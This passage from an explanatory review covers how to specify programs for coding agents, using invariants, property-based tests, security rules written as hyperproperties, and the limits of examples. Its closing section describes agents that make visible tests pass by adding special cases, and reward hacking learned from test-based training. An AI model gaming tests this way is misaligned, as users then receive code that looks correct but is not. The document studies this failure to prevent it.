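| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| CodeContests | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 38.1 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 49.7 |
| CodeContests | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| CodeContests | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 49.9 | 55.9 |

PGS beats Code-T by 5.7 to 11.6 points. Its lead over the best debugging method is smaller, and is under 3 points on LiveCodeBench, where results typically varied by about 2 points between runs. SWE-bench uses real problems from existing codebases and is closer to what coding agents do. There, PGS with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70.2% of problems, compared with 65.5% for SWE-agent, a standard agent.

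When He and colleagues inserted the properties into one set of programs, the share of silently wrong results fell from 25.3% to 12.6%, because most of the difference now showed up as failed assertions. About half of the silent errors therefore violated none of the properties. PGS also uses examples to filter out bad properties, so its results support using properties and examples together more than replacing examples.

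### BeSpec

PGS repairs the program, but sometimes the model has misunderstood the request from the start. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses invariants to find and correct such misunderstandings. Its example is a puzzle in which a player repeatedly erases a number from a list. The player may erase the number at position *i* only if it is not divisible by *i* + 1, and the program must say whether the player can erase the whole list.

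The description doesn't specify whether the remaining numbers get new positions after each move. For [1, 3], the player can erase the 1 first. If the 3 then moves to position 1, the player can erase it too, since 3 is not divisible by 2. If the 3 stays at position 2, the player can't erase it, since 3 is divisible by 3. The problem's two examples, [1, 2, 3] and [7, 7], have the answer "yes" under either reading, so they don't show which one is correct.

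BeSpec first has the model rewrite the request as numbered clauses, each with one requirement. For each clause, the model predicts behaviours that a correct program should show and turns them into executable checks. A check might test the answer's format, the result for a certain kind of input, or how the answer should change when the input changes. If a predicted behaviour contradicts one of the public examples, the model revises the prediction before using it.

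The model also writes up to 20 candidate programs, and BeSpec runs them on the same inputs. When candidates don't behave as predicted, the prediction might be wrong, so BeSpec looks for support for it in the public examples first and then in the agreement among candidates that pass them. If neither settles the question, a separate model judges the prediction from the original problem statement. BeSpec then decides whether the clause was unclear or the program had a bug. An unclear clause gets a correction, such as "after each deletion, the remaining sequence is reindexed from the front", and the model writes new programs from the revised list.

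Xu and colleagues compared BeSpec with nine other methods on four sets of contest problems, scoring two of the sets with both standard and stricter tests. Averaged over the six results, BeSpec solved 44.0% of problems with Qwen3-Coder-30B, 41.3% with GLM-4.7-Flash and 70.6% with GPT-5 mini, compared with 35.6%, 34.8% and 64.6% for the best competing method on each model. Generating many candidates doesn't explain the gain on its own, because SpecFix, which has the same limit of 20 candidates, solved 61.8% with GPT-5 mini.

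The improvement takes far more tokens and time. With GPT-5 mini, BeSpec used about 105,000 tokens and 14 minutes per problem, while a single direct attempt used 3,400 tokens and under a minute, and solved 50.7% of the problems. A model classified BeSpec's 1,063 remaining failures and attributed only 37 to a weak specification. It attributed most of the others to faulty algorithms, crashes or programs that ran too slowly. Its classifications agreed with a human's on 80% of a sample.

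## How to write a security rule as an invariant

General statements have the clearest advantage over examples in security. A rule such as "no user can read another user's messages" has to hold for every user, every page or interface that can receive a request, and every input, including those an attacker picks because nobody tested them.

Even a large set of functional tests can miss a vulnerability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features from open-source projects in which a programmer had introduced a vulnerability that someone later fixed. They kept only cases in which the vulnerable version passed the functional tests, which averaged 67 per feature.

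### A document service

Suppose that a service stores documents, and a user may read a document only if they own it or its owner has given them access. Ana owns document 1, Ben has no access to it, and `None` stands for a visitor who hasn't logged in. A programmer might write three tests:

```
def test_owner_can_read():
    assert view("ana", 1) == "Q3 budget"

def test_stranger_cannot_read():
    with pytest.raises(Refused):
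        view("ben", 1)

def test_anonymous_visitor_cannot_read():
    with pytest.raises(Refused):
        view(None, 1)
```

An agent then writes this program, which passes all three:

```
def view(user, doc_id):
    doc = documents[doc_id]
    if user != doc.owner and user not in doc.readers:
        raise Refused
    return doc.text

def export(user, doc_ids):
    if user is None:
        raise Refused
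    return make_zip([documents[i].text for i in doc_ids])
```

The export page lists only documents that Ben may read, so in normal use he requests only those. But if he writes a request by hand for document number 1, `export` will send him Ana's budget. The tests don't detect this because they only call `view`.

A fourth test, in which Ben tries to export document 1, would catch this bug but not the same mistake in the search function or in a print preview that the agent adds next month. One rule covers all of these cases: for every user *u*, document *d* and route *r*, if the reply *u* gets from *r* contains any part of *d*, then *u* owns *d* or is on *d*'s list of readers.

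The owner's test is still needed alongside the rule. A service that refuses everybody is useless, but it never leaks a document, so it satisfies the rule.

### The parts of the rule

The rule "Users may read only their own documents and those they were given" still leaves an agent with a lot to guess. For instance, it's unclear whether seeing a title in search results counts as reading. A prompt should settle seven points.

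| Part | For the document service | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone who sends a request, logged in or not | The agent checks users with accounts but forgets anonymous visitors |
| What action | Receiving a document's title, text or attachments | Search results show the titles of private documents |
| Which objects | All documents, including drafts, old versions and deleted ones | Ben can open last week's version |
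| Under what condition | The person owns the document or is on its list of readers at the time of the request | Ben keeps his access after Ana removes him |
| Over which entry points | Every route, including any added later | `export` has no check |
| Exceptions | None, even for administrators | The agent adds an override for administrators that nobody wanted |
| On refusal | Reply exactly as if the document did not exist | "Access denied" confirms that the document exists |

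Put together, the instruction is short enough for a context file:

> No reply may contain any part of a document (its title, text or attachments, in any version, including drafts and deleted documents) unless the requester owns the document or is on its list of readers at that moment. This applies to everyone, including anonymous visitors and administrators, and to every route, including search, export and any route added later. A request for a document the requester may not read must get exactly the reply it would get if the document did not exist.

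Another team might fill in the table differently, for example because its company needs administrators to be able to read everything. The user should make that decision, since the agent can't know what the team needs.

### Turning the rule into a test

The central part of the rule fits in a property-based test:

```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

PEOPLE = ["ana", "ben", "cleo"]

@given(
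    owner=st.sampled_from(PEOPLE),
    readers=st.sets(st.sampled_from(PEOPLE)),
    caller=st.sampled_from(PEOPLE + [None]),
    route=st.sampled_from(all_routes()),
)
def test_only_permitted_people_can_read(owner, readers, caller, route):
    service = new_service()
    doc_id = service.add(owner, readers, text="budget SECRET-7319")
    reply = service.send(route, caller, doc_id)
    if caller != owner and caller not in readers:
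        assert "SECRET-7319" not in reply
```

The programmer or agent has to supply a few helpers. `new_service` starts an empty copy of the service, and `all_routes` lists its routes. `send` makes a suitable request, such as a search for "budget", and returns the whole reply as text, with any ZIP file unpacked.

If the routes are view, search and export, there are 288 combinations of owner, readers, caller and route, and 24 of them expose the bug in `export`. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, so it is very likely to find one. After shrinking, the counterexample would be something like Ben exporting a document that only Ana, its owner, may read.

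`all_routes` should get its list from the application itself, because a hand-written list will go out of date when the agent adds a route. The last `if` should use the owner and readers that the test generated. If it called the service's own permission check instead, a mistake in that check would carry over into the test.

The test covers only part of the rule, because it checks for the document's text but not its title and never changes the list of readers. To check that Ben loses access when Ana removes him, the tool has to generate sequences of actions, like the one behind the photo-sharing bug described earlier. An `else` branch could require that `view` returns the text to people who may read it, which would rule out the service that refuses everybody.

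### Rules that compare two runs

One bad run is enough to prove that `export` breaks the rule. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain which rules a single run can show to be broken. They model a run as a trace (a sequence of states) and a system as the set of its traces. A safety property is a rule about individual traces that forbids a "bad thing". The bad thing must be finitely observable, so that an observer can tell at some point that it has happened, and irremediable, so that no later event can undo it. Formally, any trace *t* that violates a safety property has a finite beginning *m* such that every trace that begins with *m* also violates it.

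Access control is one of their examples. They require that for every step *i* of a trace *t*,

*rightsReq*(*t*[*i*]) ⊆ *acm*(*t*[*i*−1])[*subj*(*t*[*i*]), *obj*(*t*[*i*])].

Here *subj* is the user who requested the operation that led to state *t*[*i*], *obj* is the object involved, and *rightsReq* is the set of rights that the operation needs. The access control matrix, *acm*, is a table of each user's rights to each object. So an operation may use only rights that the user had just before it, which is what "at that moment" means in the document rule. Once Ben has received Ana's budget, the run has permanently violated the rule, even if he deletes the file.

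Other security rules don't forbid any particular run. Suppose that the search page shows Ben only documents he may read, but counts matches in everyone's documents. The test above passes, because Ana's text never appears in the reply. Yet Ben can learn what she is writing about:

| Ana's private document | Ben searches for | Ben sees |
|---|---|---|
| "merger plan" | merger | 1 match, 0 shown |
| "picnic plan" | merger | 0 matches, 0 shown |

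The service breaks the rule that one user's output must not depend on another user's secrets, where a secret is any document the first user may not read. The violation is in the difference between the two rows, so neither row breaks the rule alone. A service that showed "1 match" in both cases would be odd, but it would reveal nothing about Ana's document.

No single example can express such a rule. An example that requires "0 matches" in the first row would catch this bug, but it would apply to only one search and would reject the odd but harmless service.

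Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about the whole set of traces a hyperproperty. One of theirs, observational determinism, requires that for any two traces *t* and *t*′ of the system,

*t*[0] =<sub>L</sub> *t*′[0] ⇒ *t* ≈<sub>L</sub> *t*′.

The subscript L refers to what a user with low clearance can observe. Two runs that look the same to Ben at the start (counting his search term as part of the starting state) must look the same to him throughout. A violation always consists of a pair of runs, so they classify this rule as a 2-safety hyperproperty. They prove that one can check a rule about *k* runs as an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of *k* copies of the original.

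For the search page, this means running the service twice with different secrets and comparing what Ben sees:

```
words = st.sampled_from(["merger", "picnic"])

@given(words, words, words)
def test_search_reveals_no_secrets(secret_a, secret_b, query):
    assert ben_searches(secret_a, query) == ben_searches(secret_b, query)
```

`ben_searches` starts a new service, gives Ana a private document containing the first word, and returns the reply Ben gets when he searches for the second. In half of the eight combinations, the two secrets differ and the query matches only one of them, so the test fails. It would also fail if the reply contained something that changes for reasons unrelated to the secret, such as the time of day, so the helper has to remove anything like that before returning the reply.

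The refusal part of the document rule is also a comparison of this kind. The `view` function refuses to show Ben document 1 but crashes if he asks for a document that doesn't exist, so he can find out which documents exist by trying different numbers. A test for this has to compare his reply when Ana's document exists with his reply when it doesn't.

The exact wording of a hyperproperty can matter when an agent later edits the program. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that possible outputs are independent of secrets. If someone simplifies the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, the change adds no new possible runs, but the system now violates the rule. This can't happen with safety properties or observational determinism,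 because removing possible runs never breaks them.

Standard temporal logics, formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time, can refer to only one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, extends them to cover several runs at once. Users of coding agents need to state which two situations must look the same, and to whom, but they don't need the notation to do so.

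### Five wordings of a security instruction

Users don't always write a full rule. For the document service, the instruction could take any of these forms:

| Type | Wording | What it leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | "Make sure the code is secure." | Which threats matter, who may read what, and how and where to check |
| Named CWE | "Avoid CWE-862, missing authorization." | Who may read what, and how and where to check |
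| Required mechanism | "Call `require_reader(user, doc)` before returning a document." | Where documents leave the service, and what the function should check if it doesn't exist yet |
| Required outcome | The full rule given earlier | How to enforce it, and finding all the routes |
| Secure code sample | The `view` function, as a model to follow | Which features of the sample matter, and how to adapt them to other functions |

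*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) added a similar generic reminder to its tasks, asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities", and concludes that such a reminder doesn't make an agent think about which data to withhold. In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked older models, such as GPT-4o, to write Chrome extensions that work "correctly and securely". They deliberately left out specific constraints, such as validating external web addresses before fetching data. The most common flaw was exposing cookies, browsing history or bookmarks to untrusted code without checking who was asking, as in `export`.

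The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that numbers each type of software weakness. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) points out that a coding task describes behaviour to implement, whereas a CWE record describes a pattern of insecure behaviour. The instruction "Avoid CWE-862" directs the agent to look for missing permission checks, but doesn't specify that both readers and owners have access.

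The user also has to know which CWE number applies. Zhao and colleagues tried giving agents the relevant CWE types, which the researchers knew from the original vulnerability, and also tried asking agents to identify the risk themselves. SecGent, the system in the self-evaluation paper, searches the CWE catalogue automatically. For a task that asks for a log entry and doesn't mention security, it retrieves CWE-117, because line breaks in a message could let an attacker forge entries.

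Naming a mechanism leaves the agent less to judge. *SCGAgent* (2025) gives the example of telling a model not to convert strings to numbers with the C functions `atoi` and `atol`, and to use `strtod` and `strtol` instead. A model can follow this rule without working out whether a particular call is dangerous. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, argues that principles such as "input validation" are too abstract to determine what code to write. For access control, it recommends pointing the model to the web framework's authorization middleware, which checks requests before they reach the rest of the program.

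But the review also found programs that contain a recognisable defence and are still vulnerable, and others that are secure without the expected defence. An instruction to call `require_reader` is similarly both too loose and too strict. An agent could follow it carelessly by calling `require_reader` on only the first document in an export, which would leak the rest. Or it could write a database query that returns only documents the user may read, which is secure but breaks the instruction.

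The required outcome avoids both problems, and it's the only one of the five that translates directly into the property-based test above. Its weakness is that the agent must find every route and work out how to protect each one.

A code sample shows the agent what a correct check looks like in this codebase, but a sample from `view`, which handles one document, doesn't show how to check the list that `export` handles. Existing code can also act as an unintended sample. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents carry over the security of the code around them, good or bad, without being told to. An agent that finds the faulty `export` may therefore copy its mistake into the next function it writes.

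Combining these wordings makes sense. *MACGen* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, prompts a model to rewrite security advice under fixed headings: the CWE if there is one, what can go wrong, why it matters, how to fix it, and a short example of code before and after the fix.

For the document service, the prompt could state the full rule first, then name `require_reader` as the usual way to enforce it and point to `view` as an example to follow. Experiments can test whether any of this makes the code safer. In one, reported in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), a block of security requirements cut scanner findings per application by a third.

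### Published guidance

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025), an industry body, advises users to keep instructions concise, specific and actionable in its *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions*. The guide includes a long sample to copy from, but OpenSSF warns against pasting in parts that don't apply, because the model may then write unnecessary or even incorrect code to defend against attacks that can't happen. OpenSSF describes its recommendations as a mixture of expert opinion and advice from the literature, and invites corrections. Balter and Wheeler (2025) add in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that assistants will still make mistakes even with better prompts.

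The sample mixes several of the wordings above. It opens with a generic reminder ("Provide secure code"), then names mechanisms, such as parameterized queries, which keep user input separate from database commands. It also forbids outcomes, such as passwords appearing in the code, and calls for negative tests, which check that the program fails safely. The instruction to compare passwords and similar secrets in constant time names a mechanism for enforcing a hyperproperty, that the time a comparison takes must not depend on the secret.

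The most relevant instruction for the document service is to use "role-based access checks where appropriate". That wouldn't be enough, because Ana and Ben are both ordinary users and differ in their relationship to document 1. A general guide can't include this detail, so the user still has to write the rule specific to their application.

OpenSSF also suggests follow-up prompts that ask the model to find problems in its answer and then fix them. To investigate a concern, the user can name the part of the code and the type of vulnerability and ask for specific evidence. The guide advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, because some experiments found that this didn't help or made results worse. OpenSSF (2026) repeated that advice.

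Other organisations recommend stating prohibitions. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework for writing rules files begins with the security goal and then specifies "what must not happen". Secure Code Warrior, a vendor, offers sample rules such as "we never concatenate SQL strings".

Few projects give their agents security instructions. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled 332 context files by hand, from a collection of 2,303, and found that 14.8% mentioned security, while 75.9% covered testing. The security category includes general advice on good practice, so the share of files that state a rule as precise as the one for the document service is probably lower.

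A file in Hypha, an open-source project, comes close. By default, only clients in the same workspace can access a service, and the file lists the exceptions, such as public services that any authenticated user can reach. According to the file, this default makes explicit permission checks in every method unnecessary. The same design would have prevented the bug in `export`, because Ben could not have used a new function until someone chose to give him access.

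## How much a set of examples leaves undecided

However many examples a user gives an agent, infinitely many programs fit them all and disagree on other inputs. Suppose the user gives one example, 2 → 4. Doubling and squaring both fit it, and so does a program that returns 4 for the input 2 and 0 for everything else. A second example, 3 → 6, rules out squaring, but the formula *x*² − 3*x* + 6 fits both examples and gives 10 for the input 4, where doubling gives 8. The program that returns 0 for most inputs also fits both examples if it has one more line that returns 6 for the input 3.

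Advocates of examples accept this but say it rarely matters. They argue that a model trained on human code will usually write a program that doubles its input and hardly ever a list of special cases, so the examples only have to distinguish between the few programs the model is likely to write. The disagreement is about how often those few include the program the user wants, and what happens when they don't.

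### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose four reviewers vote on whether to release a new version of some software. Each vote is 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and a function takes the four votes and returns 1 (release) or 0 (don't release). There are 16 possible inputs, from 0000 to 1111, and the function can return either value for each one, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions.

Each example fixes the output for one input, so it halves the number of functions that fit. Eight examples cover half of all the inputs and still leave 2⁸ = 256 functions. Fifteen examples leave two functions, which differ only on the input that the user left out.

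Now suppose the user gives no examples but says that the order of the votes doesn't matter. The function can then depend only on the number of yes votes, which is between 0 and 4, so 2⁵ = 32 functions remain. Narrowing the choice to 32 functions with examples alone would take eleven examples. If the user adds that changing a no to a yes never turns a release into a refusal, only six functions remain: always release, never release, or release with at least one, two, three or four yes votes.

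| What the user has specified | Functions that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65,536 |
| Eight examples | 256 |
| Order does not matter | 32 |
| Order does not matter, and an extra yes never prevents a release | 6 |
| Both statements and three well-chosen examples | 1 |

To find out which of the six the user wants, an agent can start by asking whether two yes votes are enough for a release. If they are, it then asks about zero and one. If they aren't, it asks about three and four. A user who knows the rule needs only two examples to specify it, one on each side of the boundary. For "at least three", these could be 0011 → 0 and 0111 → 1.

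The two general statements rule out many functions at once, but they don't determine whether a release needs two votes or three, and a function that never releases anything satisfies both. The examples fix that number, but without the statements they leave the output for every other input undecided.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the problem. With 20 reviewers there are more than a million possible inputs, so a thousand examples would cover only about 0.1% of them. The two general statements leave only 22 possible functions, and five questions are enough to identify the right one.

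All of this depends on the statements being true. If the security reviewer has a veto, it matters who voted yes, so the statement about order rules out the function the user wants.

### Richer languages leave more wrong programs

The count above treats every function as a candidate. Older synthesis tools considered fewer candidates by searching a restricted language, in which most of the 65,536 functions might not be expressible. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens as the language grows. In the tools they studied, a learner proposes a program that fits the examples so far. A checker with a full logical specification either accepts the program or returns an input on which the program is wrong, along with a correct output. This input-output pair becomes the next example.

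A program is spurious if it fits the examples but violates the specification. Padhi and colleagues proved that, for any number of examples smaller than the number of possible inputs, a sufficiently expressive language has a solvable problem for which every set of that many examples leaves at least one spurious program. Enlarging the language never reduces the number of spurious programs, because every program in the smaller language is still available in the larger one.

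The effect also appeared in practice. One tool needed 19 rounds of proposing and checking to solve a small verification problem when its language had only simple comparisons of integers, and 88 when the language allowed general integer arithmetic. Across 180 problems, each of the five tools tested failed with a richer language on some problems it had solved with a simpler one. Coding agents write in languages such as Python, which can express far more than any of the six languages in that experiment.

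Another of their theorems bears more directly on the dispute. For any number of examples *m* and an expressive enough language, every learner has some solvable problem that it can't solve from *m* examples, even if the checker picks the most helpful ones. Also by the theorem, a different learner could solve that problem with *m* examples. So one can still reply that a trained model is the right learner for the problems people actually have. The theorem guarantees that the model will be the wrong learner for some problems, but not that users will often run into them.

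### From 10⁴² programs to 18

In *SynGuar*, Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) counted the programs that still fit the examples in a realistic task. The task was to find the first four words of a string and put commas between them, so that "0E-E 2 u7kuZ85" becomes "0E,E,2,u7kuZ85". The synthesiser used a small string-editing language similar to FlashFill's. The counts are upper estimates.

| Examples seen | Programs that fit all of them |
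|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ |
| 3 | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 8 | 144 |
| 10 | 144 |
| 12 | 18 |

After two examples, the synthesiser produced a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because in both examples the first separator came after two characters. It was still producing wrong programs after nine examples. The fifth, ninth and tenth examples didn't reduce the count.

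Random inputs often waste an example in this way, and fewer, better-chosen inputs can determine more about the program. In *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis*, Pu, Miranda and colleagues (2018) recovered a drawing program from 15% of the 1,024 pixels in the picture it draws.

### How many random examples are enough

Even with 18 programs left, picking one at random gives no assurance that it is close to the right one. Wang and colleagues used a classical result from learning theory to work out how many more examples would provide that assurance. Let *H* be the set of programs that are still possible, and call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs it will meet. The examples must be independent random draws from those same inputs. The argument has four steps:

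1. A bad program gives the right output for one random input with a probability below 1 − ε.
2. It gives the right output for all *m* examples with a probability below (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>.
3. There are at most |*H*| bad programs, so the chance that any of them passes all *m* examples is below |*H*|e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>.
4. To keep this chance below a chosen limit δ, it is enough that

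*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

One example left 10⁴² programs. A user might tolerate errors on 1% of inputs (ε = 0.01) and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails (δ = 0.05). The natural logarithm of 10⁴² is about 96.7, and that of 1/δ = 20 is about 3.0. Dividing their sum, 99.7, by ε gives about 9,970 examples.

An invariant helps by making *H* smaller. If general statements had cut the 10⁴² programs to 18, the same guarantee would take 589 examples. That is far fewer, but the reduction is modest for such a large cut in programs, because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of |*H*|. The error rate matters more, since tolerating errors on 0.1% of inputs instead of 1% multiplies the number of examples by ten.

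*H* shrinks as examples arrive, so SynGuar waits until few programs remain before calculating how many fresh examples it needs. For the 18 programs in the word-splitting task, an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 98% require 137 more examples, for a total of 149. SynGuar found the correct program in 14 of 16 tasks of this kind, while the same synthesiser without it, given four random examples, found it in none. Writing 149 examples by hand is impractical, so the method suits cases where an existing program can supply the outputs.

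### Why the bound doesn't stop an attacker

The guarantee covers inputs drawn at random in the same way as the examples, but attackers look for inputs that the program gets wrong.

The chat application described earlier, which mishandled a provider called `__proto__`, shows how much this matters. Suppose ordinary users type that name once in a billion requests. A program that fails only on that name has an error rate of one in a billion, far below the 1% limit. It would almost certainly pass all 9,970 examples, because they are so unlikely to include the name. But an attacker who knows about the flaw can type `__proto__` every time and make every request fail.

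Adding more examples of the same kind would not solve this in practice, because the user would need about three billion of them for a 95% chance of drawing an input that turns up once in a billion. A rule such as "for any provider name, loading returns the key that was saved" covers `__proto__`, so a program that mishandles the name violates the specification whether or not anyone has tried it. Testing the rule on random inputs would need just as many inputs for the same chance of finding the failure, which is why fast-check's list of awkward strings mattered so much.

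### What a model's expectations add

Advocates of examples object that the bound treats all the programs in *H* alike. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) makes this objection precise by replacing ln|*H*| with ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the language model assigns to a program before it asks for any further examples. If all the programs are equally likely, *p* is 1/|*H*| and the two bounds are equal. If the model gives the right program a probability of 1 in 1,000, about 990 examples are enough for the guarantee that took 9,970 before.

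So the reply is correct in principle, but it reduces the number of examples only for users who want something ordinary. Users who want something unusual need more, and if the model gives the right program a probability of only 10⁻⁶⁰, the number rises to about 14,100. The error rate in this version is still measured over random inputs, so an attacker has the same advantage as before.

The saving depends on how good the model's expectations are. Chan and Cotterell tested six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on reconstructing Python functions from examples alone. In every model, the candidate rated most probable was right far less often than the model's confidence implied. This is a serious problem for their method, which stops asking questions once one candidate has more than half of the probability. They add that the benchmark's functions may not be ones people would find plausible,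 in which case the models' expectations might suit real users better.

The functions came from the *CodeARC* benchmark (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which had been used to test larger models. The best of its 18 models was OpenAI's o3-mini, which received ten examples of each function and no description. Its first program fitted all ten examples for 67.6% of the functions, but matched the original function for only 38.9%, as judged by a testing tool that searched for inputs on which the two differed. So more than four in ten of the programs that fitted all the examples were wrong.

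It can be natural to make such an error. In one case, the hidden function tested whether all the items in a list were different, and one model wrote a program that compared them in pairs. The program gave the right answers for ordinary lists, but the hidden function used a Python set, which raises an exception for some kinds of item, and the model's program did not. A user might well have preferred the model's version, so the benchmark is stricter than many users would be.

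More examples helped only a little. When Wei and colleagues let o3-mini collect up to 10, 20 or 30 examples and gave it two chances to check its work, its success rate was 51.3%, 53.8% and 56.1%, respectively. Showing it the function's real name, such as `is_palindrome`, instead of a generic one raised success from 52.7% to 59.5%, a larger gain than raising the limit from 10 to 30 examples.

These results are from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) had similarly found that models were poor at this kind of task after ordinary training. Fine-tuning improved them a great deal, but only on problems like those in the fine-tuning data.

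### Do models follow the rule behind the tests?

Users of coding agents usually describe the program in English and add examples to settle what the description leaves open. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the examples do settle these points.

They wrote 20 pairs of rules and, for each pair, a description that fits both rules. For "remove duplicates from a list", for example, rule A keeps the order of first occurrence and rule B sorts the values. Other pairs differ on whether to take the lower or the upper middle value as the median of an even-length list, or on whether overlapping matches count when searching a text. Each pair came in six versions with different inputs, making 120 instances.

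For every instance, the model wrote one program from a prompt whose three examples followed rule A, and another from a prompt whose examples followed rule B. The two prompts had the same description and example inputs, and differed only in the example outputs. Liang and colleagues ran each program on 30 new inputs for which the rules give different answers, and on up to ten for which they agree. A program counted as following a rule only if its output matched the rule on every one of these inputs. The model "switched" if its first program followed A and its second followed B. In a separate condition, the prompt stated the rule in words.

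The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model | Followed A, description only | Followed A, tests for A | Followed B, tests for B | Followed B, stated in words | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.8 | 73.9 | 21.1 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 70.0 | 65.3 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.2 | 88.1 | 32.5 | 88.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0 | 92.5 | 66.9 | 100.0 | 60.6 |
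| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4 | 95.6 | 70.3 | 100.0 | 65.8 |

The two largest models implemented every rule, A or B, when the prompt stated it in words, so a lack of programming ability can't explain their failures with tests. The examples did have a large effect, since Qwen3.8 followed B in only 21.1% of cases when it saw the inputs without outputs. But they conveyed the rule much less reliably than a sentence did. The figures are rough because there were only 20 pairs of rules, and the 95% interval for Qwen3.8's switching rate runs from 47.5% to 83.1%. Results also varied sharply between pairs, with Qwen3.8 switching every time on nine of them and never on three.

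Most of the models' default programs followed A, and the failures came mainly when the user wanted B. This weakens the argument that a model's expectations will pick out the intended program. Logical under-determination can't explain all of the failures, because A and B disagree on all three inputs, so a program that follows A fails every test for B. Qwen2.5 still wrote such a program in 65.0% of the cases in which it saw tests for B.

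A coding agent would run the tests and try again if they failed, so it would probably switch more often than these models did. Running the tests would not catch every mistake, though. On one version of the duplicates task, Qwen2.5 wrote `list(set(data))` in response to both sets of tests. In the standard version of Python, this turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3], which looks sorted. But it turns [8, 1] into [8, 1], because the order of a set depends on how Python stores its items. An agent that tested only small numbers could see this code pass and stop.

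The experiment has other limits as a guide to agents. None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, all three newer Qwen models had their reasoning mode switched off, and each task was a single function. No one seems to have published a replication with frontier coding agents yet. The study shows that a model can fail to infer a rule from examples even when it is able to implement that rule, but how often this happens with the best current agents is unknown.

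### When examples improve the code

Liang and colleagues also tested whether examples make programs more correct on standard benchmarks, using inputs not shown in the prompt. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests, adding correct outputs to the example inputs raised the success rate of all five models by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. On HumanEval+, a similar extension of HumanEval, only Qwen3.8 showed a clear gain, of 3.2 points. On LiveCodeBench, the differences ranged from −2.3 to +1.5 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. This may be because its contest problems already come with long, careful descriptions, which leave less undecided.

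Incorrect examples lowered success rates more than correct ones raised them. Replacing the correct outputs with incorrect ones reduced Qwen3.8's success rate on MBPP+ from 79.5% to 47.4%, below the 70.9% it reached with no examples. Qwen2.5, which followed the tests less closely in the rule-switching experiment, fell from 73.7% to 63.9%. The study doesn't show that following examples more closely causes a larger drop, but a user whose model does so has more reason to check them.

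In the last experiment, the researchers assembled sets of three tests for each of 180 tasks, some good at catching faulty programs and some bad. On faulty programs not used to select the tests, the good sets caught 92.3% and the bad sets 62.0%. The models wrote about equally correct programs whichever kind of set they were shown, with differences from −0.6 to +1.1 points, all compatible with zero. Compared with no tests, the good sets raised success by 3.9 to 6.7 points, although for two of the five models this gain was also compatible with zero.

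The choice of tests may still matter, because the intervals allow a benefit of 1.7 to 5 points, depending on the model. Also, almost all of the faulty programs were made by changing one detail of a correct solution, and models may make different mistakes. But a test can reveal a fault in a finished program without showing a model how to avoid it. An agent that runs its tests can use them both to guide its writing and to find faults afterward, provided that it responds to a failure by correcting the program and not by fitting the code to the tests. *Building to the Test* (2026) examines the risk of such fitting with 222 hidden tests.

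## What agents do when the visible tests are the goal

An agent that works until its tests pass discards every program that fails them and stops at the first one that passes, whether or not it is what the user wanted. This makes under-determination more harmful, especially on hard tasks. Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of being correct and a probability *q* of being wrong but passing the tests anyway. If the attempts are independent and the agent repeats them until one passes, the probability that it delivers a wrong program is

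*q* / (*p* + *q*).

With *q* = 0.05, this is about 8% on an easy task where *p* = 0.6, but 50% on a hard task where *p* = 0.05. After a single attempt, only 5% of programs on either task would be wrong and still pass. The other wrong programs would fail a test, so the user would know they were wrong.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent sees which tests failed. It can then correct the program's logic or add a special case for the failing input, and the special case is often less work. Training can make the agent more likely to add special cases. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that a model trained with tests as its reward learns to satisfy the tests, but also to exploit the differences between the tests and what people wanted. Researchers call such exploitation reward hacking.

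The problem is older than language models. In 2015, Smith and colleagues reported that automated repair tools, which edit a faulty program until its tests pass, often produced patches that overfitted, passing the tests used to build them but failing others.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a high score on visible tests predicts that a large program works. Agents had to build 30 systems, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each system, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests.

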